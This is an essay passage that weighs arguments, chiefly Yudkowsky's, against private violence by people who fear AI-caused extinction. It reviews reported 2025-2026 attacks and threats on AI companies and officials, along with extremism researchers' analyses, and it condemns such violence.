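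Yudkowsky concentrates on premise 3. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that even someone who has abandoned all their morals has no reason to attack, because an attack wouldn't work. He thinks that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would move to other companies. Yudkowsky compares an attack to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the cancer however certain you were that the child was dying.

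This also answers the charge of insincerity. In 1945 many people feared that every country would get nuclear weapons and that someone would eventually use them. They worked for international controls. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere, because that would not have stopped governments from wanting bombs.

Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to reject a belief because someone could use it to argue for violence. He is right, since whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how it would behave, not on how people might use the belief that it would. Similarly, if a chemist discovers that a substance is poisonous, the discovery is still true even if a murderer could use it.

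The complaint about incitement is harder to dismiss, because it is about what people should say, not what is true. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders who warn of extinction have some responsibility to ask their followers to stay peaceful. But he doesn't think society should let its most unstable members decide which dangers everyone else may discuss. This argument is a good defence of someone who explains the danger and proposes a lawful remedy, but it would not excuse someone who told a frightened audience that particular engineers deserved to die.

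### How strong the argument from futility is

Yudkowsky also says that nonviolent movements are more likely to achieve their goals, especially in countries with working police. One reader of his post, who had reviewed the research, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent that peaceful ones do, but only 40 per cent that violent ones backfire. Another reader objected that successful violent groups hide what they did, and that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

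Violence has sometimes slowed the spread of a technology. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article on AI and political violence, cites research on the Swing Riots of 1830, in which English farm workers broke threshing machines. The riots delayed the machines' spread in the counties where they occurred. The workers were defending their livelihoods, so a delay in their own county helped them. A local delay would not help people who fear extinction, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them.

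So Yudkowsky is probably right that individual attacks would fail today. But his argument depends on how many companies are in the race, which could change. Suppose a worldwide ban had closed every large AI project except one, in a country that refused to join. Yudkowsky would then let states destroy that project's data centre as a last resort, because doing so would work. A private saboteur who did the same damage would achieve the same result, so futility can't explain why the states may act and the saboteur may not.

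Yudkowsky gave another reason for restraint in a 2008 essay, arguing that people evolved to deceive themselves about their own motives, especially where power is concerned. Someone who concludes that a terrible act would be best for everyone should therefore distrust that reasoning. This is good advice, but it applies to ministers as much as to saboteurs, because both have this tendency. If a government deserves more trust, that must be because its institutions correct some of its members' mistakes.

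### Authority, public reasons and accountability

Yudkowsky distinguishes a state's force from a saboteur's mainly on the ground that people can predict and avoid lawful force, because it comes from a few sources whose rules they can learn. A private attacker could also publish rules and spare anyone who obeyed them. But if one person may do this, so may everyone else with a grievance. An AI engineer would then have to satisfy people who fear extinction, people who oppose data centres and people who have lost jobs to automation, and might not know who they were.

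What states may do also depends on whether the people at risk can avoid the harm. The residents in the virus case can't escape the raid on their town by obeying a law, because only the laboratory's staff can give up the work. Announcing the raid in advance would make it predictable, but the residents would still suffer for other people's decisions. By contrast, the owners of an illegal data centre can avoid a strike by switching it off.

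One reader of the post agreed that predictable force is valuable but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its authority came from defending rules that the king was breaking, not from its official position. States can also use force unpredictably. This fair objection suggests a better answer to Coady than Walzer's preference for states. Authority belongs to bodies that follow known rules and answer to the people they claim to represent. By this standard, a stateless people's council may have more authority than a dictator, and a lone attacker has none.

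Authority is useful partly because officials usually have to give reasons that other people can check. A government that proposes to destroy a data centre must persuade allies, legislators and its own intelligence agencies, any of whom may find a mistake, while a lone attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone else. The unilateralist's curse is also far worse among millions of frightened individuals than among ten governments.

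Accountability is less clearly an advantage of states. A man who attacks a company will probably go to prison, while a head of government who orders a wrongful strike probably won't. But prison comes after the harm, and nobody can veto a lone attacker's plan beforehand. In a government, officials can refuse to carry out such an order, and voters can replace the government before it gives another.

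When a democratic government refuses to act, the decision to use force does not pass to private citizens, however sure they are that extinction is coming. Everyone else's life is at stake too, and many of them judge the danger differently. An attacker who has failed to persuade them is imposing one person's estimate of the risk on all of them. This argument is weaker under a dictatorship, where people have no say, though an attack there would still need to meet every other condition.

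In an extreme emergency, individuals sometimes need no authority to use force. If a scientist is about to release a deadly virus and there is no time to call anyone, a bystander may use force to stop him. This is ordinary defence of others against someone who is liable to be attacked, so it doesn't depend on the supreme emergency exception. Nobody worried about AI is in the bystander's position. Training a large model takes months and involves many people, the danger is disputed, and there is time to go to regulators, courts, journalists and voters.

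Authority, public reasons and accountability therefore largely explain why a private person may not do what a coalition of states might be allowed to do, even when the attack would work and the objection from futility fails. They don't justify everything that states do, because a unanimous vote in parliament would not make the children in the town liable to attack.

### Violence and threats in 2025 and 2026

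A few people have attacked or threatened AI companies and their supporters. Some of them seem to have feared extinction, but others had different reasons or none that anyone has established:

| Date | Target | Evidence about the motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI's San Francisco offices (threat) | The suspect had belonged to a group that campaigns against superintelligence |
| 6 April 2026 | An Indianapolis councillor's home | A note read "No Data Centers" |
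| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | The accused had warned of human extinction |
| April 2026, days later | Altman's home (a shot fired towards it) | None reported |
| September 2026 | An AI institute and an AI company in Montreal | Graffiti read "burn the data centers" |

The clearest extinction case is the attack of 10 April. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then walked to OpenAI's headquarters. According to the federal complaint, he told security staff there that he intended to burn the building and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. He had written online that the race to build advanced AI was likely to end in human extinction.

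In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who might have helped him. He appeared in court in July. The judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by then, so it is too early to say how far his beliefs explain what happened.

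The Indianapolis shooting had a local cause. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of councillor Ron Gibson less than a week after he supported a data centre in his district. Residents had been protesting about the centre's effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. Nothing in the reports suggests that the attacker was worried about superintelligence.

The motive in Montreal is less clear. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, connects the vandalism to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but police gave no motive, saying only that about ten people had smashed windows and sprayed graffiti. One of the buildings belonged to the research institute Mila, which would be an odd target for people who fear extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning about it.

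Campaigners against superintelligence have condemned the violence. After the threat in November 2025, the protest group Stop AI said it had expelled the suspect and warned the police. After the April attack, Yudkowsky wrote that Altman should have no fear of "fire in the night", and that leaders on his side were "begging their people to not be violent". A reader of his post had heard that both Stop AI and PauseAI, another protest group, had earlier rejected the Texas suspect's open interest in violence.

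Another reader suggested that the attacker might have wanted to show how strongly he believed in the danger. A reply said that, according to the criminal complaint, he had told people this. If so, he treated violence as the test of a real belief, as do the critics who call peaceful believers insincere. Yudkowsky accuses some supporters of faster AI development of taunting worried people about this because they expect violence to discredit the other side.

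### What researchers of extremism say

Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, distinguishes fear of extinction, which is based on a prediction, from grievances about things AI has already done, such as costing someone a job, raising electricity prices or harming a relative through a chatbot. He thinks this fear leads to violence only if the person finds the prediction credible and believes no legitimate way to prevent extinction is left.

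He adds that AI often causes harm that no identifiable person decided to cause. Angry people may then turn on whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local politician. Institutions also adapt more slowly than the technology spreads, which makes peaceful remedies seem hopeless.

These conditions are too common to explain violence by themselves. Veilleux-Lepage notes that hundreds of millions of people share such anxieties, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them by April 2026. The same is true of belief in extinction. Many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, and they have overwhelmingly responded by publishing papers, signing letters or continuing to work.

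Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, since distrust of government could produce both. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it. Abrams distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology from those who add complaints about technology to an existing ideology. Attacks on AI companies could come from either group.

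People who promote AI may also be making violence more likely. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) warn that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Yudkowsky's argument from futility carries a similar risk, because a reader who accepts that stopping one company achieves nothing, and who has no hope of a treaty, may conclude that no peaceful option is left.

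But lawful opposition has already had some success. Veilleux-Lepage cites an estimate that it blocked or delayed $98 billion in data centre projects between March and June 2025. He warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, because that would give people with legitimate complaints more reason to think nobody will listen.
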